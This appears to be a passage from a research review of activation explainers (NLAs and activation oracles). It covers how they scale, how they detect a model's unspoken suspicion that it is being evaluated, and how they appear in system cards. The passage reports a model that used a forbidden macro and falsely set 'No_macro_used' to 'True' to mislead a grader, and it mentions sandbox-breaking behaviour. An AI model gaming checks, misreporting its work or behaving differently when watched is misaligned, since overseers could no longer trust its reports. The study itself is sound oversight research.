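Model size may not explain the improvement in the first column, because the models come from three companies and each row is one NLA from one training run. Only the two Gemma models belong to the same family. If the improvement between them had continued at the same rate for each doubling in size, the share for a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 68%, compared with 76.4% for Llama.

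Differences in training alone can also have a large effect. The NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained had a lower share of unsupported claims than Anthropic's, by almost nine percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and about five for Gemma-3-12B. The gap between the two released Gemma NLAs is about seven points, so differences in training could account for most or all of it.

The behaviour score is closer to what an auditor wants to know, and it was worst for the largest model. That isn't good evidence of a decline either, because the judge's ability to predict behaviour depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Llama's behaviour may be harder to predict from one activation.

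Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs for three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on five tasks with known answers. They trained all three NLAs on the same data, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model. Scores improved during training for all three, though sometimes only a little. On a text classification task, the Opus NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tasks, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two NLAs throughout training. Opus 4.6 may represent more useful information, in activations that are harder to reproduce in full. Its verbalizer, a copy of a more capable model, may also make better guesses from the same amount of information. The three NLAs also differed in training length and computation per step, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the results as independent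 demonstrations rather than a comparison of scale. The results do show that the method still works on a frontier model for questions of this sort.

In one check, however, the rebuilt activation that changed the rhyme on Haiku 3.5 did not change it on Opus 4.6. This may be another case where the choice of layer did not carry over between models.

The most consistent result across model sizes is the ranking of confidence measures. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, forced choice ranked first and the written number last on all four oracles. It is reasonable to expect the same order on a somewhat larger model, but the largest of the four target models is only 3.3 times the size of the smallest, and all the answers were secret words.

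### Measuring suspicion on Opus 4.6 itself

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reports of suspicion directly on Opus 4.6 rather than inferring from small models. They had no answer key, so they made three kinds of change that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the NLA reported more or less suspicion as expected.

They first compared evaluations with real use. The evaluations were seven tests of alignment, including the blackmail scenario, and nine tests of capability. The real use consisted of coding sessions from inside Anthropic, conversations that users had agreed to let the company train on, and conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations were useful because alignment tests are full of threats and crimes, and an NLA that reported suspicion of a test in response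 to any unpleasant story would have done so for these conversations too. The NLA rarely reported suspicion on any of the real material.

On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the NLA's text indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own output never expressed any. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks, and 16% on transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude's website.

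The researchers chose 5% because the measure had flagged 4% of the coding sessions, which they took as a rough level of noise. That figure comes from only 50 sessions, so an evaluation at 6% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary coding work. SWE-bench Verified is well above that noise level. But the benchmark is public, and its name sometimes appeared in the NLA's output, so Opus 4.6 may have recognised the problems from its training data, which isn't quite the same as suspecting that someone is watching.

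The second change was to steer the model towards or away from an announcement that it is being tested. On six evaluations, the NLA's reports moved as expected in both directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also went back to transcripts from an earlier audit, in which researchers had steered away from the announcement with increasing strength on nine alignment tests. Six of the nine showed almost no suspicion to begin with. On the other three, the NLA's reports of suspicion and the suspicions the model itself voiced both fell steadily as the steering got stronger. The model's own statements show that steering changed how it treated the situation. The NLA's reports alone could not show this, because steering alters the activations that the NLA reads and so could change its text even if the model treated the situation the same way.

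The third change made the prompts more realistic, and reports of suspicion fell or stayed level. Claude rewrote only the users' messages. The system prompts, which set up the task and describe the available tools, stayed the same because many of the tests depend on them. Any cues in those prompts would have remained, so the experiment may understate how much realism matters.

All three results would occur if the NLA detects suspicion, but also if it only reports how closely the material in an activation resembles a test. Evaluations look more like tests than real conversations do, realistic prompts look less like tests, and the steering directly adds the idea of a test. The flagged conversations rule out only a crude version of this second explanation.

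The most awkward result came from the blackmail test, where the NLA reported suspicion less often than the model expressed it. This is partly because the sample of tokens was small. If a 3,000-token response contained a 40-token remark about a test, a random sample of 50 tokens would include part of the remark only about half the time.

Sampling can't be the whole reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations of tokens right next to such a remark also didn't mention suspicion. Either the model's suspicion outlasted the remark and the NLA missed it, or the model can apparently suspect a test for a sentence and then carry on as if it didn't, or at least without encoding the suspicion where this NLA could read it. In both cases, an explanation that doesn't mention suspicion is weak evidence about the rest of the transcript. This limitation appeared on the frontier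 model itself, and nothing in the record on small models indicated it.

The measured figures also depend heavily on how many explanations the researchers read per transcript, since one is enough to flag it. If each of the 50 explanations had the same independent chance of indicating suspicion, a figure of 26% would mean a chance of about 0.6% per explanation. Reading 10 explanations per transcript would then flag about 6% of transcripts, and reading 200 would flag about 70%, with no change in the model's beliefs.

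That is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the measure is directionally correct but not that it is calibrated, and recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions. On that reading, the study supports the claim that Opus 4.6 is more suspicious in SWE-bench Verified than in ordinary conversation. It doesn't give a probability that the NLA's sentence about a "constructed scenario" is true.

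### Explainers in system cards

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. In its February card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lists activation oracles among the interpretability methods it tried as practical tools. Two months later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it then considered its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that card, reports that the activation verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe activations. According to the summary, the verbalizer may confabulate, but the card treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence.

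On Opus 4.6, claims about the text were more likely to be true when they recurred, but nobody has shown the same for claims about what a model believes or intends.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a better-supported example from the Mythos Preview audit. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its answer that set "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's text described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone can confirm from the code that the model used a macro and that the line is false. The code does not show whether the model intended to mislead, but the NLA's interpretation is plausible because a false statement of this kind has few other uses. Still, a model might write such a line out of habit, without checking whether it was true.

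Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic looked for signs of unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview's activations, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model behaved differently. This addresses whether the suspicion affected the model's behavior, which no explanation can show alone.

Later cards state their overall conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The rating rose because models' actions during incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low. Such a rating combines many kinds of evidence about a whole model, so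 a reader can't infer from it how far Anthropic would trust a single explanation.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model that differ only in their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic relies on interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that judgements about risk categories in these model cards are ultimately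 based on "vibes".

How far an explainer's reports can be trusted depends partly on how often the models are suspicious, even if the explainer itself gets no better or worse. The invented explainer reports 90% of real suspicions and raises a false alarm in 5% of other transcripts. If the share of test transcripts with real suspicion rises from 30% to 60%, the share of its alarms that are true rises from 89% to 96%. But among the transcripts where it raises no alarm, the share with a suspicion it missed rises from about 4% to 14%. An auditor who wants to treat good behaviour in a test as reassuring needs the transcripts without alarms to be free of suspicion, so the explainer becomes less helpful for that purpose as models become more suspicious.

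A model that often voices its suspicions also gives researchers many transcripts in which they have good reason to think a frontier model was suspicious, which they lacked for Opus 4.6. They could hide the remark from the sample, apply the explainer to tokens shortly before it, and count how often the explainer reports suspicion. If the count were high, they would need to compare the explainer with a model that reads only the preceding text, since that text might already look staged. A low count would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the explainer misses suspicions the model is about to voice. The test couldn't measure false alarms, since a model that says nothing may still be suspicious, but it would replace part of the inference from small models with a measurement on the frontier model.
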